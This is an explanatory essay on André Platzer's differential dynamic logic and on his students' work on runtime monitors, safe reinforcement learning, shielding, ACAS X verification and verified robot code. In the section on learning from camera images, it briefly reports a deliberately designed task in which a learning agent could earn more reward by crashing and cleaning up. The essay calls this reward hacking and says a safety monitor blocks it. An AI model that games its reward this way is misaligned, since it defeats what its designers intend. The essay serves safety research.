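# André Platzer's students, verified control and the idea of guaranteed safe AI

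## Platzer's logic and the researchers he trained

André Platzer is a computer scientist who works on proving that computer-controlled machines stay safe. He took his doctorate at the University of Oldenburg in 2008, taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh until 2022, and has since held an Alexander von Humboldt professorship in Germany. The question behind his work, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *André Platzer* page, is "how we can trust a computer to control physical processes". Engineers call the combination of a computer and the physical process it controls, as in a car, aircraft or robot, a cyber-physical system. Platzer's answer is differential dynamic logic, or dL, in which an engineer models the machine and its surroundings and then proves what holds after every possible run of the model. His students and colleagues later applied the logic to controllers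 that learn. Their results combine a model of the world, a definition of safety and a proof connecting the two, and advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" want the same combination for AI systems in general.

One crash in a trial is enough to show that a design is unsafe, but trials without a crash show much less, which is why proof is needed. As Platzer pointed out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), a car can meet infinitely many combinations of speed, distance and timing, and no finite set of tests covers them. He gives the example of a car that brakes too late to avoid hitting the one ahead. The mistake was to keep accelerating earlier, when nothing yet looked wrong, so judging whether an action is safe means considering everything that could follow from it.

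### A car on a straight road

Take a car at position p with velocity v, and an obstacle standing still ahead of it at position o. The controller has two options: accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. Once it has picked an acceleration a, physics takes over. Position changes at rate v and velocity at rate a, or in symbols p' = v, v' = a. After at most T seconds the controller gets another turn, and the cycle repeats. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, introduce dL with this car. They add a small disturbance to the acceleration. Without it, their model is:

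```
( ((?G; a := A) ∪ a := −B);  t := 0;  {p' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*
```

This is called a hybrid program because it mixes the discrete steps of a computer with the continuous motion of the car. The sign := sets a value, the semicolon means "and then", and ∪ is a free choice between two options. The test ?G discards the run if the condition G is false at that point, so the car can accelerate only when G holds. The differential equations inside the braces run for any length of time, provided the condition after the & stays true. Here that condition prevents the car from rolling backwards and the clock t from passing T. The star repeats the whole sequence any number of times, including zero.

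The program does not specify which option the controller takes, or how soon within the T seconds its next turn comes. This is deliberate because, as Platzer (2019) writes in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, nobody knows exactly what the other agents on a road will do, and a coarser model is easier to reason about even when designers know every detail of their own controller.

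What should G be? A car that brakes from velocity v at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. If it first accelerates for the full T seconds, it covers vT + AT²/2 and ends up at the higher speed v + AT, from which it must still be able to stop. So acceleration is acceptable when

```
G:   o − p  >  vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
```

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and gets a new decision every half second. If it brakes at once, it stops in 40 metres. If it accelerates for half a second first, it travels 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres per second and then needs another 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of 54.35 metres. With an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the car can therefore still stop in time if it brakes now, but not if it accelerates until the next decision.

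### One proof for every trip

The claim that the car is safe takes a form that recurs throughout this line of work:

```
init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe
```

Here ctrl is the controller's choice, and plant is the motion that follows. The formula [α]P is true in a state if P is true after every run of α from that state. For the car, init requires that A and B are positive and that o − p > v²/(2B), meaning the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The condition safe is p < o. Because the differential equations may stop at any instant, "after every run" covers every moment of the trip, including those between the controller's turns.

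A car that never moves would satisfy this formula too. For that reason, dL also has angle brackets, and ⟨α⟩P is true if at least one run of α ends with P true. In a 2012 survey, Platzer uses a stoplight instead of the obstacle and pairs the safety theorem with a second theorem, that for every point on the road, some position of the stoplight lets the car get past that point.

Nobody can go through the runs one at a time, since there are infinitely many. The proof goes through a loop invariant instead, a condition J that survives each round of the loop. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, state what one has to show:

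```
init → J              J holds at the start
J → [ctrl; plant] J   one round preserves J
J → safe              J rules out a collision
```

For the car, J is the condition o − p > v²/(2B), which means that the point where the car would come to rest if it braked now, p + v²/(2B), lies short of the obstacle. J holds at the start because init includes it, and it rules out a collision because v²/(2B) is never negative. The proof then only needs to show that a single round preserves J. If the controller brakes, the stopping point does not move, since p grows exactly as fast as v²/(2B) shrinks. If the controller accelerates, the stopping point moves forward, but G guarantees that it is still short of the obstacle after T seconds, and therefore at every earlier moment as well.

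The proof covers trips of any length because, if one round preserves J, then by induction any number of rounds does. Many competing methods compute the states that a system can reach, and Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, count the unlimited time horizon among dL's main advantages over them. The proof also leaves A, B, T and o as letters, so the theorem holds for both a sports car and a loaded lorry, as long as each meets the assumptions. The starting condition is no stricter than necessary. For the stoplight car, Platzer shows that braking keeps the car behind the line exactly when the corresponding inequality holds, so from any other state even immediate braking would fail.

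The theorem depends on the assumptions that the obstacle stands still, the brakes deliver B, and the sensors measure position and speed correctly. If ice keeps the brakes from delivering B, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer guarantees anything about the car.

Proofs about real machines are long, and Platzer led the development of a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to build and check them. No algorithm can decide every formula of this form, so a person often has to supply the key idea, typically the invariant, while the software carries out the routine steps. According to Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, the trustworthiness of KeYmaera X's theorems depends on less than 2,000 lines of its code being correct. He adds that the formal proof is only part of the benefit. Attempting a proof also reveals missing safety conditions, since an engineer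 who starts with unrestricted acceleration can't finish the proof without adding a condition like G.

### From the model to the moving car

The model doesn't specify whether to accelerate when G holds, so the theorem covers both a controller that brakes at every opportunity and one that accelerates whenever it is allowed to. Such a model is called a control envelope. It permits every action the proof covers, without specifying which one to take. Prebet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deliberately simple car whose controller sets the velocity directly and must keep the position above zero. Their envelope accepts any v with p + Tv > 0, which is infinitely many velocities from every state. They recommend making envelopes as permissive as the proof allows. Envelopes are appealing for machine learning because a neural network can choose the action, and nobody has to understand how it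 does so, provided that each choice falls inside the envelope.

Somebody still has to check that it does, and the obvious checks come too late. An alarm that sounds when p reaches o goes off only once the car has collided. An alarm that sounds when the invariant J fails is also too late, because the car can then no longer stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a water tank whose overflow sensor goes off only after the tank has overflowed. Their method, ModelPlex, instead checks whether some run of the verified model leads from the state before a step to the state after it. In dL this condition is a formula with angle brackets, but it contains loops and differential equations and would take too long to evaluate while the car is driving. So the theorem prover derives in advance a formula of plain arithmetic that implies the original and can be evaluated in time proportional to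 its length. Where the arithmetic formula is stricter than the original, the monitor raises some false alarms, but any step that passes is still one the model allows.

ModelPlex yields two monitors that matter most here. The controller monitor looks at a decision before it reaches the engine or the brakes. For the car, with a superscript plus for values after the decision, and again without the disturbance and a few conditions on signs, it is:

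```
(  a⁺ = A   and  o − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
   or
   a⁺ = −B  and  o − p > v²/(2B)  )
and  p⁺ = p,  v⁺ = v,  o⁺ = o,  t⁺ = 0
```

The last line requires that the decision change only the acceleration and the clock. In the earlier example, the car is 50 metres from its obstacle. If the controller issues a command to accelerate, the monitor compares 50 with 54.35 and returns false. The system then discards the command and brakes, which needs only 40 metres and passes. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the invariant held before a decision and the decision passes, the invariant still holds afterwards.

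The model monitor checks the car's actual motion against the model. After t seconds, the new position should be p + vt + at²/2 and the new velocity v + at. If the car brakes on ice, it will be going faster than v − Bt, and the monitor will return false. If the car starts in a permitted state and the monitor keeps returning true, Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees that the real car is safe if the model is. The guarantee no longer holds once the system stops fitting the model.

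The two acknowledge that by the time the model monitor detects a deviation, it may already have caused harm. They therefore add a prediction monitor, which works out in advance whether a deviation of limited size could cause harm before the controller's next turn. Without a limit on the deviation, there is no guarantee. Real sensor readings also never satisfy an exact equation, so an engineer has to build measurement error into the model, or the system will repeatedly fall back to its emergency action. Platzer thinks the weak point is perception. In his 2019 account of the path to autonomy, he describes strong guarantees for control but a "not so rosy" picture for sensing, where he says the true challenge is to establish how wrong a sensor can be.

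### The researchers

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Team* page names sixteen alumni of Platzer's group and separately lists Stefan Mitsch, who developed ModelPlex with Platzer, as an external researcher. Mitsch took his doctorate in Linz, not under Platzer. He worked at Carnegie Mellon as a senior systems scientist (a research faculty post) and became an associate professor at DePaul University in Chicago in September 2023, according to DePaul's *Stefan Mitsch* page. His research there still combines design-time proof with runtime checks, and his own page, also titled *Stefan Mitsch*, includes the correctness of machine-learning components among his research aims.

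As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, Rose Bohrer worked on the risk that the prover itself could be wrong. She was the main student on a project to verify the theory behind KeYmaera X, according to her account on WPI's *KeYmaera X Verification* page. She wrote a proof that the rules of dL are sound and had it checked in Isabelle, an independent proof assistant, while collaborators did the same in another one, Coq. With Yong Kiam Tan, Mitsch, Magnus Myreen and Platzer, she then built VeriPhy, which turns a verified model into executable machine code through a chain of proofs. The resulting program takes commands from any controller, rejects those that fail the monitor, and handles rounding by calculating with intervals. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* page says the interval calculations are also backed by proofs in Isabelle. Bohrer now supervises doctoral students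 at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, and her more recent work includes trans game studies, according to WPI.

Tan's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon concerns differential equations. The car's equations have a simple solution that can go straight into the arithmetic, but many others do not, so a proof has to work from the equations themselves. Tan developed ways to do this for safety, liveness (that the system eventually gets where it should) and stability. The university's School of Computer Science gave the thesis its distinguished dissertation award for 2022.

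Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and Khalil Ghorbal, both alumni of the group, applied the logic to particular machines. Jeannin is the first author of the study that Platzer's overview cites for the verification of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Ghorbal co-wrote a 2013 paper with Mitsch and Platzer on obstacle avoidance for ground robots.

Nathan Fulton connected this work to machine learning. He was a doctoral student in Platzer's lab and a core developer of KeYmaera X, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Nathan Fulton* page. A controller monitor works the same way whether a programmer or a learning algorithm produced the action. Fulton and Platzer used this to restrict an algorithm's trial-and-error learning to permitted actions, a method they named Justified Speculative Control. Fulton went on to Amazon Web Services and IBM. IBM Research's *Nathan Fulton* page lists him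 as senior research scientist and manager for AI models for code and structured data.

### Mellea

At IBM, Fulton and Hendrik Strobelt lead the development of Mellea, an open-source library for writing programs that use language models. In an interview with IBM Research, Strobelt calls its central pattern "instruct-validate-repair". The program sends the model an instruction, checks the answer against requirements, and has the model try again if the answer doesn't meet them. Strobelt's example is an invitation to an office party that should be engaging and no longer than 100 words. Fulton gives the example of a legal brief, where the program can pick out the citations and look up whether the cases exist. He argues that a system that fails one time in ten is unacceptable if nobody can tell where it will fail.

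Mellea resembles ModelPlex in that a component nobody can fully predict makes a proposal, and a separate check at runtime decides whether it goes through. But the car's monitor is derived from a theorem, so a decision that passes it keeps the car clear of the obstacle, provided the model is accurate. A Mellea requirement is chosen by the programmer, and passing it shows only that the output meets that requirement. An invitation that passes the length check is short enough, but no calculation can establish that it is "engaging". If an invitation is rejected, Mellea has to call the language model again, and the next draft may be no better. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can't wait for another proposal, so ModelPlex needs a fallback action that has been proved safe.

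Mellea does not provide a safety proof of this kind, and Fulton does not present it as derived from dL. The interview mentions his doctoral research only in the introduction, as part of his career.

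## Simulation experiments: learning only among actions proved safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. A car trained this way crashes while learning to avoid crashes, and nothing guarantees that it will stop crashing when training ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), which was partly funded by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposed a method called Justified Speculative Control (JSC), in which the program learns which actions work best among those that a dL proof has shown to be safe.

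### Justified Speculative Control

JSC uses both ModelPlex monitors. At each turn the model monitor (MM) compares the last step with the verified model, and the result determines whether the controller monitor (CM) gets a say in the next action:

```
repeat until the episode ends:
    if MM(previous state, last action, current state) is true:
        choose among the actions for which CM is true
    otherwise:
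        choose any action
    act, observe the new state and the reward, update the learner
```

The learner can be anything that chooses actions and updates itself from the results, from a simple table to a neural network.

The "otherwise" branch gives the method its name. Once the model has failed to predict what happened, the proof no longer covers the situation, and Fulton and Platzer consider the learner justified in speculating until a step matches the model again. ModelPlex was designed to respond more cautiously, by switching to a fallback action. The case for speculation seems weak for small deviations, because a car that has slid slightly further than predicted is usually still better off braking than accelerating, even if no theorem covers it.

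The safety theorem assumes that init → [{ctrl; plant}\*] safe has been proved and that the learner starts in a state satisfying init. It also assumes that the model is accurate, meaning that whenever the controller takes an action that ctrl permits, plant permits what happens next. Every state the learner reaches then satisfies safe, from the first step of training onwards. The proof does not depend on the reward, so even a learner rewarded for crashing would not crash. The theorem does not cover speculation, because the learner has no reason to speculate when the model is accurate.

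### A cruise-control example

Fulton and Platzer tried JSC in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another and adjusts its speed. Their model tracks only the gap between the cars and how fast it is changing. At each turn the follower can back off, which accelerates the cars apart, or close in, which accelerates them towards each other. It can also hold the gap constant if it is already constant. Under the model, the follower may always back off, but it may close in only if it could still avoid a collision by backing off from the next turn onwards.

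Suppose backing off reduces the closing speed by 5 m/s every second and closing in raises it by 2 m/s. The follower chooses an action once a second, and the gap is currently shrinking at 4 m/s. If the follower closes in, the gap shrinks by 5 metres over the next second and the closing speed rises to 6 m/s. If it then backs off, the gap shrinks by another 6²/(2·5) = 3.6 metres before it stops shrinking. The controller monitor therefore allows closing in from 10 metres, which leaves a gap of 5 metres after the first second, but rejects it from 8 metres, which leaves only 3.

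If the follower closes in from 10 metres and something outside the model shrinks the gap by another 2 metres, the follower ends up 3 metres behind the lead car, closing at 6 m/s. The model monitor detects the jump, but no available action can prevent the crash. Even if the follower backs off at once, the cars collide about 0.7 seconds later.

### The results

The learner in the experiments was Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran the resulting controller from 12,848 starting states. They left out states from which even the hardest braking would end in a crash. After 100,000 training steps, with an accurate model, the outcomes were:

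| Outcome | JSC | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the lead car | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The zero follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the implementation works. But the constrained learner, JSC, fell behind the lead car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's own table shows that it fell behind more than five times as often as ordinary Q-learning, although they write that it did so significantly less often.

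They correctly report that JSC followed steadily from more states, and take this as a sign that it learns more efficiently. But ordinary Q-learning crashed from most states, so it had far fewer chances to follow steadily. Of the states from which each method did not crash, Q-learning followed steadily from 3.1% and JSC from 3.7%. After 10,000 training steps, the figures were 4.0% for Q-learning and 2.4% for JSC. With the monitor, the follower seems mostly to have lost the car ahead where it would otherwise have crashed. This is compatible with the theorem, which a follower that always backs off would also satisfy.

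In another experiment, the simulation shortened the gap by 2 units with a probability of 5%. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, JSC crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states respectively, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of JSC's crashes to the disturbances. JSC probably crashed from so few states partly because it usually dropped far back, where losing 2 units matters little.

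They also tried rewarding the learner, while it speculates, for getting back to states where the model's predictions hold. The number of crashing states fell from 3 to 2 with 5% disturbances, from 18 to 16 with 25%, and from 41 to 34 with 50%. With only one count for each setting, differences this small could be chance. Fulton himself later criticized the technique in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), where he, Hunt and colleagues wrote that it seems to work for small, intermittent errors but is "not a particularly principled approach". They wanted the system to work out why its prediction had failed, correct the model and derive a new controller with a new proof.

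### When nobody knows the right model

Earlier that year, Fulton and Platzer (2019) had taken a step in this direction in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. After every step, the algorithm discards the candidates that the latest observation contradicts. The next action must pass the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates.

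Suppose the cruise-control designer doesn't know whether the car responds to commands at full strength or at half strength. The gap to the car ahead is 9 metres and shrinking at 4 m/s. At full strength, closing in for a second would leave a gap of 4 metres, and the follower would then need 3.6 metres to avoid a collision, so closing in would be safe. At half strength, it would leave 4.5 metres, but the follower would need 5 because its braking would also be weaker. The learner may only take actions that are safe under both models, so it has to back off. A second later, the cars are moving apart at 1 m/s if the car responds at full strength, or still approaching each other at 1.5 m/s if it responds at half strength. Measuring their relative speed therefore rules out one model, and from then on the learner only has to satisfy the other.

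The theorem requires at least one candidate to be accurate, though nobody has to know which. No observation ever contradicts the accurate candidate, so it stays in the set and its monitor has to approve every action. The remaining candidates must also always have at least one permitted action in common. The algorithm can eliminate wrong candidates faster by preferring actions that distinguish the candidates, as backing off does here. Fulton and Platzer prove that, with probability 1, only the accurate model then remains in the long run, provided that every state offers, for each wrong candidate, an action that is safe under all candidates and exposes the error.

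The candidates can come from programs that edit a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the differential equations, tightens the controller's guard to match and adjusts the proof. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Engineers still have to anticipate how reality might differ from the original model, but they don't have to write every proof from scratch.

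Fulton and Platzer multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor, drawn anew for each of 1,000 training episodes. The new method never crashed, while JSC crashed 204 times, and it also collected more reward than JSC. They gave the new method a set of models that included the true one, as the theorem requires. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs did not extend to the code that ran.

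*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), by Feng, Zhu and colleagues including Platzer, replaced the fixed list of models with bounds that tighten while the system runs, because a fixed list describes uncertainty crudely. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. If the train can command braking at rate B, it can rely on a braking rate of at least θB − φ, calculated with the lowest possible θ and the highest possible φ. Suppose B is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 1 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is then 3 m/s², and the train needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and cut the upper bound on φ to 0.25 m/s², the guaranteed rate rises to 4.5 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 44.4 metres. The designer proves the envelope safe once, with the bounds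 as symbols, and the system fills in their values as it runs. The method can also handle unknown functions, such as the slope of the track at each point.

Because the measurements are noisy, a bound can be wrong, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. This is a concession, since Fulton and Platzer had argued in their 2018 invited paper that a safety analysis can't ignore a disturbance with a probability of 5%, because it might still happen on a long drive. Feng and colleagues accept a limited risk of error in exchange for less caution, and they let the learner practise using this "safety budget".

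### Learning from camera images

In the cruise-control experiments, the learner gets the gap and the relative speed directly from the simulator, but a real car has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues at MIT and IBM addressed this problem in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Platzer was not a co-author, but the method relies on dL models and KeYmaera X.

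They first train an object detector to find the objects that matter for safety. It learns from artificial pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background in different positions. During reinforcement learning, the controller monitor checks each action against the detected positions, and if the action fails the check, the program substitutes a randomly chosen safe one. The learner sees the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the safety model doesn't represent.

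The guarantee now also depends on perception. Hunt and colleagues assume that the detector places every relevant object within ε of its true position, and their envelope leaves room for this error. They also assume that the models of the physics and the controller are right, that the system starts in a safe state, and that every state it reaches by safe actions offers another safe action. Under these assumptions, they prove that the learner stays safe throughout training. They also prove that if the underlying algorithm would normally find the best policy, it will now find the best safe one.

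They tested the method in four simple simulated environments, against an unconstrained version of the same learning algorithm, PPO. The figures are medians over at least four runs:

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs and avoiding Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
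| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the clearing-up task, the agent earns reward for picking up messes, and new messes appear whenever it hits an obstacle. The task is deliberately designed so that the agent can earn more by crashing and cleaning up afterwards, which is an example of reward hacking. The monitor prevents this without changing the reward. In cruise control, the constrained learner collected far more reward than PPO, which suggests that the poor following in the 2018 experiment was not an unavoidable result of enforcing safety. Both learners struggled with the two obstacle tasks.

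Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That may often be true of the assumptions about physics, but the assumption about the detector is much stronger, since it has to hold for every relevant object in every image. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor's calculations leave the pedestrian out, and it will approve driving straight on. Unlike JSC, the method has no model monitor that might detect the problem. Fulton and colleagues were more cautious in their 2019 workshop paper, conceding that it is difficult even to define correctness for a vision system.

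### JSC and shielding

Another group presented a very similar idea, called shielding, at the same 2018 conference as JSC. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules written in temporal logic, a language for statements about order and timing. For example, a rule might forbid a controller to close a valve within three seconds of opening it. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. An algorithm treats the rules and the model as a game against the environment and works out which moves keep the controller in a position from which it can always obey the rules. The resulting shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects unsafe actions after the learner chooses them.

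JSC works like the version with the list. The main difference is that JSC's list comes from a dL proof, which usually needs a person to supply the key idea, whereas an algorithm computes a shield automatically. In return, the proof covers continuous positions and speeds over an unlimited time. The shield's finite model quickly becomes unmanageable because the effort of constructing it grows exponentially with the number of states, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Fulton and Platzer see another advantage in explicit differential equations, because the running system can compare the equations' predictions with what it observes.

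In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues sort 47 studies by what happens to an unsafe action. They put JSC and its 2019 successor under "action masking", where the learner can choose only from safe actions. They put the methods of Alshiekh and colleagues and Hunt and colleagues under "action replacement", where the system swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. A third class, "action projection", substitutes the safe action closest to the one the learner chose. The survey includes an earlier method, from 2014, although Fulton and Platzer had described JSC as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning.

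Krasowski and colleagues also compared the three classes on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. All the methods stayed safe, and replacement performed best on average. Performance improved further when the learner lost some reward each time the safety check intervened. Fulton and colleagues had found the opposite in an Atari game, where penalising rejected actions made the learner perform worse and did not steer it away from danger. The tasks are quite different, so it's unclear how far either result generalises.

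Shielding became the common name for this approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats action masks as one form of shield and credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues. Platzer and his co-authors now use the term too, calling their 2025 method adaptive shielding and counting JSC as an earlier example of the approach. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) cites their work.

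### Beyond overriding the learner

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory started with ModelPlex and then looked for an alternative. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 project there called "A ModelPlex Approach to a Verified Robotics Code Kit". The project extended earlier proofs about aircraft collision avoidance to build a fallback controller, which takes over when only a particular action can still prevent a collision. A larger project funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory is applying the approach to keep autonomous aircraft inside their test range.

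The team then realised that a fallback controller and a main controller can interfere with each other. If the main controller keeps steering toward danger and the fallback keeps turning the aircraft back, the aircraft may stay safe but never arrive. In a follow-up project, Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning, the team set out to prove properties of the trained neural network itself. (This project is separate from the method of almost the same name by Hunt and colleagues.) The laboratory used automatic solvers to check whether small networks meet a requirement over a whole range of inputs, and in one case to adjust a network's weights until it did. This approach requires more of the network than a monitor does, and Kouskoulas and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are generally too difficult to obtain.

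In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch similarly objects that shielding, including JSC and the work of Hunt and colleagues, lets the learner optimise only among options that engineers have already worked out and verified. Mitsch proposes also using the proof during training. A monitor normally returns true or false, but the same arithmetic can measure how close an action comes to breaking the rule. In the cruise-control example, closing in from 10 metres leaves 1.4 metres more than the follower needs, and from 8 metres it leaves 0.6 metres too little. If the reward includes this margin, the learner finds out that an action is dangerous without crashing. After training, a separate tool uses VerSAILLE, a method Mitsch developed with Samuel Teuber and Platzer, to check whether the network always stays inside the envelope. Where it doesn't, the developers can retrain the network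 or keep a monitor for those situations.

Mitsch also suggests a remedy for controllers that stay safe by making no progress towards their goal. A proof that a system can reach its goal often contains a measure of that progress, and this measure could become part of the reward. A cruise-control learner would then be rewarded for keeping up with the lead car. Mitsch lists this idea among the open challenges and presents no experiments.

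## Case studies: aircraft, ground robots and trained neural networks

In the learning experiments, the researchers mostly chose both the system and the model. They did not have that freedom with ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration was already developing when Platzer's group set out to verify it.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. All its advisories concern vertical speed. It picks them from a table of scores that the designers computed by optimisation. The optimisation heavily penalises a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also gives each advisory a small penalty, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them constantly.

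The table covers about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advisories, far too many to put into a hybrid program. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore kept the table out of the proof in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory prevents a near collision. They proved in dL that the regions are correct, then checked whether the table gives each advisory only inside its region.

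Their model has two aircraft. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft carrying ACAS X also flies straight as seen from above, but its pilot can climb and descend. After most advisories, the pilot has up to five seconds to react and must then accelerate towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of g or more.

Suppose the two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 5,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second, and ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. After nine seconds, they are 500 feet apart horizontally. If the pilot responds at once, even the slowest permitted climb has gained 186 feet by then, so the advisory is safe. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, that climb has gained only 61 feet, and the advisory is not safe.

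The researchers wrote each region in two ways. The first is a formula about every future moment of the encounter, which suits a proof. The second is a list of inequalities about the present state, which a computer can evaluate quickly. They proved the two equivalent. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) offers an automatic way to derive the inequalities and reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still uses the theorem as a test case for transferring a proof from one version of a model to another.

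Assuming a three-second delay, Jeannin and colleagues found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of all points), where the table gives an advisory outside its safe region although a safe one is available. The other 97.7% include points from which no advisory passes the test, so not all of them are safe. The percentage also depends heavily on which points are counted. In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues ran this kind of check only on the 196 billion points where ACAS X had previously reported no conflict. They again found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

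Many of these counterexamples are harmless. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, but the first model assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever. The 2016 study therefore added a second kind of region, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14% of the table), depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot responds.

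Some counterexamples did reveal faults in the table. In one, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. Without any advisory, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. The table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off about 155 feet higher, and about ten seconds after they would have crossed, the intruder passes within 67 feet of its altitude. The first advisory created this danger, though a later one might still prevent it. The researchers traced the problem to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began improving. Simulation could also reveal such faults, and the 2016 study describes a similar case that the ACAS X team had also found that way.

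In a case from the second check, both aircraft are descending and the table gives the pilot an advisory to maintain the descent. No later advisory can then prevent a near collision, because even the strongest descent advisory requires a descent barely faster than the current one. An advisory to climb instead would have prevented the near collision.

The study falls well short of proving ACAS X safe. The model assumes perfect knowledge of positions and speeds, a single intruder and no turns. It omits the adjustments ACAS X makes to the scores in flight, for example near the ground. ACAS X also interpolates between the points in its table, but the check covered only those points, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later removed one of the model's restrictions in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance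 Games in ACAS X* (2021), which treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot can manoeuvre too.

### From proof to running code

The ACAS X team could compare regions and table on a computing cluster, where one check took about eight days. A robot has to evaluate its monitor on board before every action, and a rounding error or a compiler bug could undo the proof. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, addressed this problem with a robot that drives along a corridor. If d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the top speed and ε the longest time between decisions, the core of its controller monitor is:

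```
(d ≥ εV  and  0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)   or   v⁺ = 0
```

A robot with a top speed of half a metre per second that makes five decisions a second can therefore keep moving only if it has at least 10 centimetres of free space. Otherwise it has to stop. Several theorem provers share the work of carrying this rule into machine code:

| What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|
| The model is safe | KeYmaera X |
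| The monitors and the fallback keep an arbitrary controller safe in the model | KeYmaera X |
| Intervals of machine numbers can stand in for exact numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| Compilation preserves the program's behaviour | HOL4, with the CakeML compiler |

The model always permits stopping, so the program can stop the robot whenever rounding makes the test result uncertain. A proof checker verified in Isabelle/HOL also rechecks the proofs from KeYmaera X, so a false safety proof would be accepted only if both systems failed.

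Some links remain unproved. Bohrer and colleagues translated definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 by hand, and they trust a handwritten parser, the software that solves the arithmetic and the cores of the provers. They also assume that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory. Their physical assumptions are unproved too, although a model monitor signals an error when those assumptions are violated.

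The team ran the generated code on commodity robot hardware. Their model assumes the robot can stop instantly, which they justify by its low speed relative to its braking power. A faster robot would need a model that includes braking distance.

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used a more realistic model, in which robots steer along curves, take time to accelerate and reach their waypoints within a tolerance. They proved that the robot respects speed limits and that it can reach its waypoint. The corridor theorem has no equivalent of the second result. VeriPhy again carries the guarantees into executable code.

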